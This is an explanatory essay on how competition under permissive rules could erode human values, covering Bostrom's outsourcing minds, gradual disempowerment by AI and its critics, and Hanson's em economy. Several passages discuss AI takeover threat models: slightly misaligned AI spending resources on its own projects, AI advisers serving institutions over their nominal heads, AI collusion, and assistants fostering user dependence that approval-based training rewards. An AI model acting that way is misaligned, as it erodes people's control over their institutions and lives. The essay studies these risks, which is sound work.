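# Competition under permissive rules and the loss of human values

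## The argument and its terms

The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have done most to develop the hypothesis that competition could lead to the loss of human values in the long run. If agents compete freely and can copy or redesign themselves at will, those that devote the most resources to copying themselves and acquiring more will come to make up most of the world, and whatever they have no use for (leisure, art, friendship, perhaps even consciousness) will take up less and less of it. This could happen without anyone wanting it or breaking a law.

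Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, asked whether evolutionary pressure would change what people's descendants want. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described two futures in which it does, one where minds outsource their functions until nobody conscious remains and one of unending drudgery. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls the process "value erosion" and counts privacy and relative equality among the values that global economic competition may already be eroding. Here, value erosion means a fall in the share or the amount of resources that go to things people value for their own sake.

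A more neutral term is "evolutionary future", which Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines as a future where competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and people who take the idea seriously disagree about whether it would be. Bostrom thinks it could be a disaster but does not claim it will happen. Hanson expects it, and in a post on his blog Overcoming Bias he accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, including their values.

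### From variation to dominance

The core of the argument comes from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's theory down to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass their fitness on to their offspring. None of this mentions genes. A population would evolve, he noted, even if culture did the passing on, and the "individuals" could just as well be molecules or whole species. Put firms, sects or software minds in their place, add a legal order, and the argument runs:

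1. Agents differ in their traits, including what they want.
2. They pass those traits on to children, copies, successor firms or imitators.
3. Some of the traits make an agent grow or multiply faster.
4. The legal order does not penalise those traits.
5. So agents with those traits make up a rising share of the total.

Selection is the process that ends in step 5. The legal order in step 4 is a permissive framework, which forbids force, theft and fraud but otherwise leaves agents free to live, trade and reproduce as they choose.

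The logic is sound, but a real population may not meet the conditions. Lewontin complained in 1970 that biologists had accepted selection among units other than individual organisms with almost no direct evidence. Claims about selection among firms or communities need direct evidence too. Step 2 is the weakest, because firms change their habits and children disagree with their parents.

Step 4 matters less to the argument than one might expect. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that selection continues under any government that allows enough variation. Lineages good at winning influence over the government would spread under a democratic world government that rationed the right to reproduce, and lineages good at pleasing mobs would spread where mobs enforced the norms. The law changes which traits selection favors. Bostrom uses the term "fitness function"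 for the relation between an agent's traits and how fast it multiplies in a given environment, including its laws.

Lewontin reports an experiment that illustrates this. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues grew two variants of a self-copying RNA molecule in a test tube. In the ordinary mixture both doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other. When the mixture contained a chemical inhibitor, the resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, and from equal numbers, the resistant variant would outnumber the original by about 42,000 to one within an hour. The molecules were the same in both mixtures, and only the inhibitor gave one variant an advantage. A legal order, even a permissive one, has a similar effect, because it holds back agents who are good at stealing but not those who are good at saving.

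The erosion of values follows from step 5 only with the further premise that the things people value slow growth. Dafoe generalises from safety, arguing that just as rivals in a race cut corners on safety, any trade-off between a human value and competitive performance gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice the value. This pressure exists only where there is a trade-off. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates the premise with another of Spiegelman's experiments, in which viral RNA copied itself in a dish of raw materials, batch after batch. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat, and after 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

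The picture is vivid but somewhat loaded, because Spiegelman's RNA had a single task and its food was supplied. An agent in an economy has to trade, plan, cooperate and deal with surprises, and some of what people value may help with that. Bostrom rightly leaves open which human traits resemble the protein coat. His list of things worth keeping includes humour, love, game-playing, literature and parenting. He says the dispositions behind them were adaptive in the evolutionary past, but asks what grounds anyone has for confidence that they will remain so.

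One answer to this argument is that evolution produced consciousness and reason, and the last few centuries have brought longer lives and greater wealth, so perhaps the process has a good direction. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view. He replies that this record may be luck. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any observers would still find themselves on one of the others, with a history of success behind them. And even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, a good trend can stop being good. These replies remove a reason for confidence but do not show that the trend will turn bad. Bostrom sees no strong reason to assume that the dystopian course is the default, or that it isn't.

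### The arithmetic of shares

Take two groups under a permissive framework, with assets that return 5% a year. The reinvestors put the whole return back, so their wealth grows at 5%. The spenders use a fifth of their return on things they enjoy, so theirs grows at 4%. The reinvestors start with 1% of all wealth and the spenders with 99%. With continuous compounding, after *t* years,

reinvestors' wealth ÷ spenders' wealth = (1/99) × e^((0.05 − 0.04)*t*)

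The two are equal when *t* = ln 99 / 0.01, or about 460 years. Another 460 years and the reinvestors hold 99%.

If the economy speeds up so that assets return 100% a year and everybody's habits stay the same, the spenders still use a fifth, and the growth rates are 100% and 80%. The crossing point then comes at ln 99 / 0.20, or about 23 years. (With annual compounding, it comes at about 480 years in the slower economy and 44 years in this one.) Such growth rates sound absurd for an economy of human beings, but less so for emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, since Bostrom thinks their population could double in days.

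The time to equality depends on the gap between the growth rates, which is the return multiplied by the fraction spent. A group that spends little on pleasure therefore loses its lead slowly. If it spent a fiftieth of a 5% return, the reinvestors would take some 4,600 years to draw level. Even the 460-year figure holds only if reinvesting remains the winning habit throughout. Assadi observes that technology has lately changed too fast for any one set of practices to take over, which may be why so many apparent competitive handicaps survive, such as the heavy restriction of nuclear power. He adds that selection will have time to catch up if technical change slows or stops.

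### A falling share and a falling amount

In this calculation, the spenders lose share without becoming poor. When the reinvestors catch up, the spenders are about 96 million times richer than when they started, and they are still getting richer. Lewontin made the same point with bacteria. If two strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster becomes a larger share of the total, even though neither runs short.

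Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. He illustrates them with what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep their consciousness and spend some of their resources on activities worthwhile in themselves. In the first sense, these agents might lose what they own to fitter rivals until they have nothing left and die. In the second, they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but account for an ever smaller share of the population and its wealth.

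Bostrom also counts the second outcome as a disaster, because of the lost opportunity. Space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have used for something meaningful go instead to agents that use them only to grow. He concedes in a footnote that strict property rights might protect what the eudaemonic agents already own, but these rights would not protect the rest of the universe.

But a falling share is a loss only if the fast growers take something the slow growers would otherwise have had. If the fast growers create new wealth, the slow growers may be no worse off, and could be better off through trade. Bostrom grants this. His goal is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total above zero, and he allows that property-owning robots with no feelings could help by increasing it. So a falling share is evidence of loss, but how strong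 that evidence is depends on whether the groups are dividing a fixed stock.

Total growth probably has a limit in the long run, since an increase of 96 million times would take a great deal of the planet's resources. Once the total stops growing, anyone whose share keeps falling also has less and less in absolute terms. Economists have worked out a case where this happens with property and contract fully intact. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, only two things determine which consumers survive: the accuracy of their beliefs and their discount factors, meaning how much weight they give to later consumption relative to present consumption. Their later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), explains the mechanism. Suppose two traders hold the same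 beliefs and get equal satisfaction from each doubling of consumption. If one weighs next year's consumption at 0.96 of this year's and the other at 0.95, the ratio between what they consume drifts by about 1% a year, much as in the calculation above. Because total resources have a ceiling in this model, the less patient trader's consumption goes to zero, even though every trade is voluntary.

This is the best formal support for the argument, but it is weaker than it might seem. The impatient trader consumed early, as he preferred, and the patient trader who ends up with nearly everything still consumes it. Impatience disappears in the model, but enjoyment continues. Values erode only if patient traders care about different things from impatient ones, or if caring about the right things makes an agent impatient. The proof also doesn't carry over to every economy. Blume and Easley found that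 when markets are incomplete, tastes can matter for survival and the result can fail. They also report a model of theirs in which only profit-maximising firms survive and the economy still ends up inefficient, so survival shouldn't be taken as proof of merit.

### Three routes

The sums above describe replacement, where agents stay as they are and one kind crowds out another. Values can also erode without anybody disappearing.

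Competition may change agents. Dafoe, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, said that technology makes new practices possible, and military and economic competition forces people to adopt them. Once one group adopts a practice that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group. Farming is the standard historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, Assadi writes, but their land fed more people, and over thousands of years the foragers had to move away, die and be replaced, or change by taking up farming themselves.

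Blume and Easley suggest that in a slow market people may copy one another faster than trade can shift wealth between them, while in a busy financial market wealth may shift faster. So the 460 years apply only to replacement, and a habit that spreads by imitation could take over much sooner. Change within agents is also harder to reverse. Assadi notes that if competition alters what people want, a later generation that manages to stop competing and choose its future will base that choice on the altered wants.

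The remaining route can operate before any competitor has won. Bostrom observes that powers which foresee defeat may cut back on their eudaemonic activities before rivals overrun them, so that effects which would otherwise take ages appear at once. A state that expects to fall behind might, for example, close its orchestras this year. The expectation need not be correct. If every state believes that keeping orchestras makes it more likely to lose a war, the orchestras will close even if the belief is false, so their disappearance would not prove that music is a competitive disadvantage.

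### Four questions for each case

The cases differ a great deal, from imagined races between the stars to religious communities with large families. Four questions make them comparable:

- What do the rules allow?
- What wins?
- What do people lose, and do they lose it in share or in amount?
- Which rule would change the result, and does that rule name an end?

Ground rules limit what agents may do to one another without prescribing what they should live for. A designed end is an outcome or way of life that a rule exists to bring about. The law against theft is a ground rule because, although it affects who prospers, a monk and a stockbroker can both obey it. Bostrom holds that a society's arrangements always partly define which types are fit, and proposes deliberately adjusting them in favour of eudaemonic types. This is a broad designed end, and he thinks only a singleton, a world order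 with one decision-making power at the highest level, could keep it in place. Hanson thinks the only way out is to stop evolution or slow it almost to a stop. That would require a strong civilisation-wide government and risk slow decay, and he does not think it worthwhile.

The last question can be hard even in the toy case of the reinvestors and spenders. The rules allow both ways of life, but the spenders' share of wealth shrinks, and the amount they hold also shrinks if growth runs into a limit. A flat tax on all returns specifies no end, but it only delays this outcome. A tax of one half cuts the growth rates to 2.5% and 2% and puts off the crossing point to about 920 years. Refunding the spenders for what they spend on enjoyment, at the reinvestors' expense, would hold the shares level, but an official would have to decide which spending counts as enjoyment, and the rule would then specify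 an end. A levy that rises with the size of a holding avoids that decision because it slows the largest holders whatever their wealth is for. It works until a large holder learns to split itself into many small ones, which would be easy for an agent that can copy itself.

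## Minds and institutions that outsource their functions

The first scenario in *The Future of Human Evolution* starts with agents that can copy themselves. Technicians freeze a human brain, slice it, scan the slices and run the reconstructed network as software. Bostrom calls the result an upload, which is another word for an emulation. Some emulations make many copies of themselves, and the copies compete for work. He then imagines this sequence:

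1. Researchers learn to isolate single faculties of an emulated mind, such as arithmetic, and to connect them with faculties from other minds.
2. Modules that follow a common standard cooperate more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads. Other modules specialise in translating between rival standards.
3. Emulations stop doing their own accounts and buy time on an arithmetic module. Later they hire a language module to put their thoughts into words.
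4. Eventually they hire an executive module, which scans their goals and makes their personal decisions for them.
5. Some emulations prefer to keep their faculties, much as some people like to knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, so they lose ground to the rest.

No purchase in this sequence breaks a law against force, theft or fraud, and each makes sense at the time. Someone who hires an accountant loses nothing important. But by the end, there may be nobody left for the modules to serve. Bostrom describes a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything alive today, with no being whose welfare matters.

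He thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one made of neurons, so he objects to the kind of machines these would be, not to machines replacing biological minds. To show why intelligence alone doesn't make something matter, he points to complex things that people already treat as tools. They close a corporation that no longer benefits anybody, and they don't think a neurosurgeon harms anyone by removing a diseased brain module if the rest of the brain works better afterwards.

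In the second scenario, workers remain conscious but have no leisure. The most successful do nothing but repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Mindless outsourcing, the first scenario, can reduce the amount of conscious life to zero, whereas unending drudgery might leave far more conscious beings than exist today, but with no time for love, sport or literature.

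Bostrom claims only that if unguided competition leads to either of these outcomes, preventing it would take deliberate control of the process. He does not predict either one, and he treats what to do now as a separate question. Ten years later he restated the case in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which deals with futures in which many powers compete after the arrival of advanced machine intelligence. There he added the image that made the idea famous, a Disneyland without children, but he phrased the section's heading as a question, "Unconscious outsourcers?"

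### Past progress and present comfort

Bostrom's point about the planets where life died out early, which he calls an observation selection effect, weakens the natural reply that competition has worked out rather well so far. He adds that studying evolutionary history in more detail might avoid this problem, but he doesn't attempt it.

The argument applies more strongly to the distant past than to the recent past. Observers must have had ancestors that evolved intelligence, but they need not live longer and earn more than their great-grandparents. The gains of the last two hundred years therefore need another explanation. Bostrom's is that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that the desires they inherited do not maximise their number of descendants in the modern world.

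Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few men do, because people evolved to want sex and to care for children and have no great desire for reproduction in the abstract. Couples in rich countries also have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and social organisation stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that people would eventually have closer to as many children as they could. They might evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to contraception, or a culture hostile to birth control might spread before genes had time to change.

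Average income rises only if the economy grows faster than the population. On Bostrom's account, it has done so because two things limit population growth. People have only a modest interest in having children, and humans reproduce slowly, with a woman having at most about one child a year and each child taking about fifteen years to mature. Emulations would remove the second limit immediately. The first would disappear soon after, since some people would happily make thousands of copies of themselves, and those copies would be just as willing to do the same.

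This is a good argument that present prosperity could be temporary, but a weaker one for the second scenario, because wanting many descendants is a different trait from being indifferent to music. A man who donated to many sperm banks could still love opera. The disequilibrium claim shows that selection for copying has barely begun to act on people. For that selection to produce a world without play, play must also be a competitive disadvantage, which Bostrom presents as an open possibility.

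### Art and humour as costly signals

Play has survived so far, which is one reason to think it might continue to. People danced and joked long before the modern era, so the recent disequilibrium can't explain why they do it. One evolutionary explanation is that such displays are hard-to-fake signals of quality. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so peahens can judge his health by it. Similarly, wit may show intelligence, and a lavish party may show wealth or powerful friends. If future minds also needed to prove their quality to one another, they might keep art and humour, and perhaps consciousness, for that purpose.

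Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he has three doubts. The first is that many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to attract. This doubt doesn't apply to every kind of display, since the description of flamboyant display that Bostrom quotes includes nations building huge road systems and landing people on the Moon, which have nothing to do with mating.

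He also suspects that better ways of proving one's quality will emerge. Lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches, and future auditors might inspect a client directly. An audit would still be hard to fake but easy for an honest client to pass. Courage and loyalty are harder to check in a human being than a bank balance is. But an emulation's mind is a file that someone could open and test, so even those qualities might become auditable, which makes his doubt strongest in the future he is describing.

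His last doubt is that displays can survive without being valuable. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth, and other men prove their toughness through gang violence. Future signals might resemble the nightingale's song or the toad's croak. This is the strongest of his three doubts, because it holds however technology develops. Even if signalling ensured that minds kept spending resources on display, the displays might not be ones that anyone today would want to preserve.

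### Would human-like minds stay competitive?

The weakest assumption in the first scenario is that splitting minds into separate modules is more efficient than keeping them whole. Bostrom himself notes that a mathematics module might need to fit a particular language module, and that both might need to fit the same executive module. The most efficient unit could then be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind.

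He refers to a related literature in economics that goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase asked why firms exist if markets are efficient, and answered that using a market has costs of its own, such as finding a supplier and agreeing on terms. A firm keeps a task in-house when those costs outweigh the savings. The same reasoning applies to a mind. Let *c* be what it costs a mind to do a task itself, *p* the price a specialist charges, and *t* the cost of explaining the task and checking the result. Outsourcing pays when

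*p* + *t* < *c*

Suppose a mind spends 10 units of computing on its accounts. A specialist charges 2 units, and explaining the work and checking the result take 3 more, so the mind saves half by buying. Suppose choosing its next project also takes 10 units and the specialist charges 2, but conveying everything the choice depends on takes 12. Buying would take 14 units, so the mind goes on choosing for itself. If a common standard and faster connections cut the 12 units to 6, buying takes 8 and the mind hands over this decision too. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the disagreement is about *t*, the computing needed to hand over a task. However little specialists charge, a human-like mind will hold together as long as *t* stays high for the functions that make it a mind.

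Bostrom gives reasons to expect *t* to fall. Emulations could copy modules at will, send high-bandwidth signals between parts of different brains, and use architectures that neurons cannot support. Human-type minds may be the best design only under the limits of human neurology. He allows that standardisation might prove almost completely unworkable, but sees no compelling reason to be confident that it will. This is a fair statement about the burden of proof, but it shows only that the scenario is possible.

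Even if minds do split into separate modules, the world would lack conscious experience only if neither the modules nor the larger structures they form feel anything. Bostrom does not argue that they would feel nothing, but he says that most people would value such structures only if they had a capacity for conscious experience. A bundle as complex as a human mind could also have a radically different architecture and might have no experiences, so proof that human-sized bundles are the most efficient would be only partly reassuring.

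### Institutions that stop needing people

Bostrom observed that people close down corporations that serve nobody. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what happens if people lose the ability to do so. Their scenario does not require emulations or a population explosion. In it, AI systems improve step by step, and firms, governments and audiences each use them where they work better than people. Humans gradually lose influence over society as a whole, without any AI seizing power.

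They start from two ways people keep large institutions serving human ends. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit. Institutions need human participation to function, so they have had to look after the participants to some degree even where nobody made them. For example, an employer who needs healthy workers has a reason to care about their health apart from kindness or law. AI that can replace human labour and thought weakens the implicit kind directly, and weakens the explicit kind along with it.

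In the economy, people lose both their wages and their say in what gets produced. Most people have that say through their wages, because firms make what people with money will buy. If most income no longer passes through workers, firms have less reason to make what workers want.

In culture, AI systems come to produce much of what people read, watch and hear. Until now, a culture could drift only so far from human needs, because it needed living, working people to carry it. A movement that persuaded its members to stop eating would die out. Once machines can do the work and pass on the ideas, that limit no longer applies. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, thinks this is a great point, though his *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is otherwise critical.

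According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, considers liberal democracy a historical aberration that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. A state that gets its revenue and security from machines needs such citizens less. Politicians may still sign the laws while AI systems advise on what to pass, draft the text and interpret it.

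The comparison with rentier states, which live off oil or mineral income and so depend less on taxing their people, suggests at most that states with an independent income tend to abandon their citizens. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so this need not happen where citizens' institutions are already strong.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one domain add to losses in the others, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Single remedies are therefore fragile. For example, a tax on AI companies that pays everyone an income would solve the wage problem only while the state remains accountable to the people receiving the money. The same feedback could also preserve the present arrangement, because people start out with nearly all the wealth, votes and attention. Something would have to push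 the system toward decline, and competition is the best candidate.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case people lose influence but may grow richer, and in the absolute case they lose control even over the conditions of their own lives. As with the spenders and reinvestors, the first is a fall in share and the second a fall in amount. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the most comfortable version of the relative case, in which humanity is numerous and prosperous but has permanently lost any meaningful say in where civilisation goes.

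Conscious life survives in this scenario, so it is the milder one on Bostrom's scale. It is also closer to the present, because firms and ministries can hand over decisions to software without brain emulation. Selection works mostly by imitation. Managers who refuse to automate can look at their rivals and change course within a year, so their companies need not die out over generations.

### Owners, rivals and rebels

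Davidson's main objection is that people may stop earning wages but still own the machines, the land and the shares. Unless AI systems earn money of their own, all the income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, copying will push those wages down towards subsistence, and governments could also tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Wealthy people would remain the customers for culture, so their tastes would still shape it. He expects extreme concentration of wealth among a small number of people, which is bad but is not the disempowerment of humanity. In terms of values, this resembles the case of the patient trader who ends up with nearly everything and still enjoys it.

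Defenders of the paper reply that owning shares is less secure than it sounds. During rapid technical change it is hard to own a representative portion of the economy, because new wealth may arise in companies that ordinary investors cannot buy into. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but took little part in the new source of wealth. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses his savings to theft or confiscation can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on capital cannot, so he depends far more on the state to respect and protect his property.

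Davidson's main objection concerns the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. He finds it hard to see how they could lose control if their AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems reliably do what their operators want. Truthful AI advisers far cleverer than they are would warn them of the danger, and the group would be small enough to strike a deal. In rough notes written after spending a couple of days with the paper, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

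The reply is that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from officials who collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the rates and could spend the proceeds. It still collects in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say in the rates or the spending. Likewise, an AI system that works for a ministry might serve the ministry's interests over those of the minister. However, the way English kings lost their powers fits an account of open struggle at least as well as one of gradual erosion. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those precedents in mind.

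Davidson also builds the strongest version of the argument he can. He imagines some twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their products. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned. People who use them with little oversight make large profits, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, for instance that it is fine to let an AI spend resources on its own projects, or that what happens in twenty years is no concern of theirs. People who want truthful AI deploy less of it and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Those who join in to keep up tend to change their beliefs to match. This version of the argument looks most like selection, because the beliefs meet Lewontin's conditions: they vary, spread, and affect how fast their holders' wealth grows. Davidson found it more convincing than he expected.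 He still doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem at more than a hundred times human speed.

He would also leave much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to see it and respond. That is sensible if people keep wanting the same things while they wait. In the strongest version of his argument, what they want changes, and Assadi's worry about later generations applies.

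The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper by Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was still very far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He thinks a critical mass of AI systems would have to collude against people, and he sees no sign that Chinese and American systems would collude with each other. He notes that an individual today has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against one person. The argument does not need collusion, however. Early farmers displaced foragers through separate decisions to farm, without conspiring against them. Cowen's question about control is harder to answer. If ordinary people have never steered their institutions, they have no control to lose, and Kulveit and colleagues have to rest their case on the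 implicit influence people have had without exercising control.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the sociological objection that in scenarios of this kind every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, disruptive technology has met organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Expectations alone can make people act, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people bring about because they expect advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. Bostrom's powers also act on an expectation when they cut back on art because they foresee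 defeat, but Jedlička's rebels act to stop the change.

The omission is real, but his examples don't support his case as well as they might. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of need to disappear. They do consider revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting.

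Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might absorb the loss of jobs better than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls the spread of AI more tightly. This is a good reason to expect several different futures in the short run. In the longer run, though, blocs also compete with one another, and one that keeps people in roles that machines could fill more cheaply bears the extra expense. The Party's control over AI also might not protect anyone's influence except its own.

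The two sides disagree about whether alignment would solve the problem. In an online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter suggests that corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its operators, would deal with it, but the paper disagrees. Duvenaud's reason, in Wilbin's summary, is that competition can produce a race to the bottom even if everybody's personal AI is perfectly aligned with its user. Much of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "aligned". If it means that an AI does what its developer asks, the race remains possible, because the developers are racing. If it means that AI systems serve humanity's considered interests taken together, the problem is solved by definition.

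### Signs in present use

A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more support for its empirical claims. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide the largest set of relevant data so far in *Who's in Charge?*. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations between consumers and the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, or to hand over their moral judgments or the actions and decisions that involve their values. They do not count every lost skill, such as the ability to navigate by the stars when someone has GPS. In Bostrom's sequence, their threshold falls somewhere between hiring the arithmetic module and hiring the executive module.

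Some users have already used something like the latter. In one pattern, people asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, received word-for-word scripts with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, and seem to have sent them with little or no change. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, the potential for distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

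Users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This matters for competition because a company that trains its assistant on short-term approval could end up encouraging this kind of dependence without meaning to, and its product would be more popular as a result. Sharma and colleagues also conjecture that teams of people and AI assistants will outcompete people working alone well before AI systems work by themselves, so important work could reflect distorted values early on.

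The ratings measure potential harm, mostly from single transcripts, and cannot show whether anybody lost influence over an institution. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of users who send feedback may have changed. Two of the authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two others helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not an independent test of the theory.

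Researchers have not settled what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone, and warns that people may not detect small losses of control before they have given up authority. Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing useful assistance from harmful displacement first among their research priorities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes two quantities. One rates people's effective influence from 0 to 1 at a given moment, and the other reflects how likely a loss is to be permanent. A low score on the first could be temporary, and only a loss with no realistic way back counts as permanent disempowerment. The first score doesn't measure how influence is spread among people, though, so it can't distinguish Davidson's outcome, where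 a few owners keep everything, from one where everybody keeps a little.

### Rules for handing things over

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to let AI agents act through corporations with human owners, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to be among the controls that weaken while remaining formally in place. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) identifies short-sighted policy as another cause, which is a further reason not to rely on legislators to act in time.

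A tax on AI income that pays everyone a share is a ground rule because it doesn't prescribe a way of life, but it maintains people's incomes without protecting their influence. A law reserving certain decisions for humans would protect their influence more directly. But it would also make human decision-making an end in itself, and Davidson thinks refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake because people are often selfish and incompetent.

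One option is a rule that every delegation must be revocable. People already delegate to lawyers, pilots and pension funds while keeping ways to change the instructions or take the authority back. The rule would forbid only permanent handovers and would leave people free to decide how to use their authority. However, the right to take back a decision is of little use to a company that would go bankrupt by exercising it.

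The rule fails sooner for emulations, because an emulation that has handed its choices to an executive module may have no part left that would want them back. Legislators would have to intervene before the sale and list the faculties that no mind may give up. To do that, they would need a view of what makes a mind worth having, and the rule would then specify an end to pursue.

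## An economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson describes a future economy of emulations that remain whole minds, unlike the minds in Bostrom's first scenario, which break up as they hand their functions to specialists. Hanson's emulations have friends, jokes and ambitions much as people do now, and competition affects them through their wages. He sketched this economy in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and developed it at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls emulations "ems".

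*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, lists the three technologies the scenario needs: fast and cheap computers, fast and cheap brain scanners, and good models of brain cells. Hanson thinks engineers could copy a brain without understanding intelligence, knowing only how its small parts behave, just as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works. He therefore guessed that emulations would arrive before any other software able to replace human workers wholesale. Progress in other kinds of AI since 2016 makes that order look doubtful, but the argument about wages requires only that workers can be copied. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes much the same argument about AI systems that can do any work a person can.

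### How copying lowers the wage

A shortage of human lawyers can keep their pay high for years, because raising and training another one takes more than two decades. Copying an emulated lawyer's file produces another trained lawyer right away. In an example Hanson gave in 1994, a lender offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would have a life worth living, and she may agree even if it has to start out in debt for its hardware.

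Suppose that running a mind costs $1 an hour for hardware, power and cooling, and that contract lawyers earn $5 an hour. A copy working as a contract lawyer can pay its lender up to $4 an hour and still cover its running costs. Other lenders see the same opportunity and fund more copies. Each one adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, and lending stays profitable until the wage reaches $1.

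Most lawyers can refuse to be copied without changing the outcome. If one won't let her copies work for less than $4 an hour and another will accept $1, copies of the second fill the market. Hanson thinks a few willing minds would be enough, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The first lawyer loses her job even though more lawyers are working than ever. Nobody has robbed or deceived her. Every copy was paid for with a voluntary loan, and she keeps her savings.

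A shortage of hardware wouldn't keep wages up. As Carl Shulman points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), people would go on making copies and bid up the price of computing until it met the falling wage. The copied mind would break even with or without a shortage, and the owner of the hardware would keep the gain from the higher price. Growth elsewhere in the economy could help, since extra labour lowers wages only if capital and technology fail to keep pace, as Epoch AI notes. Hanson's economy doubles about once a month, but mostly because the number of ems is growing.

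Hanson's own estimate is looser than the $1 example. He expects that once engineers have scanned about a thousand people and found about a thousand useful ways to adjust the resulting minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities. Economists call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until most people earn only enough to live on. Even the economist Bryan Caplan, who listed ten weaknesses of the book on Econlib (2016), accepts this part. In another Econlib post he calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological people over the last few centuries, but thinks it would work well once people could copy minds like software.

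### What leisure costs

A mind that spends a fifth of its hours on leisure pays $1 for every hour it runs but earns only 80 cents on average. Savings of $1,000 would cover the gap for 5,000 hours, about seven months as the mind experiences them. But Hanson expects a typical em to run at a thousand times human speed, and at that speed the money would last five hours of ordinary time.

The example assumes that the best workers never stop. More generally, let *c* be the cost of running a mind for an hour, *w* the wage for an hour of ordinary work, *h* the fraction of its hours that the mind works, and *q* its output in a working hour compared with an ordinary worker's. The mind pays its way when

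*w* × *q* × *h* ≥ *c*

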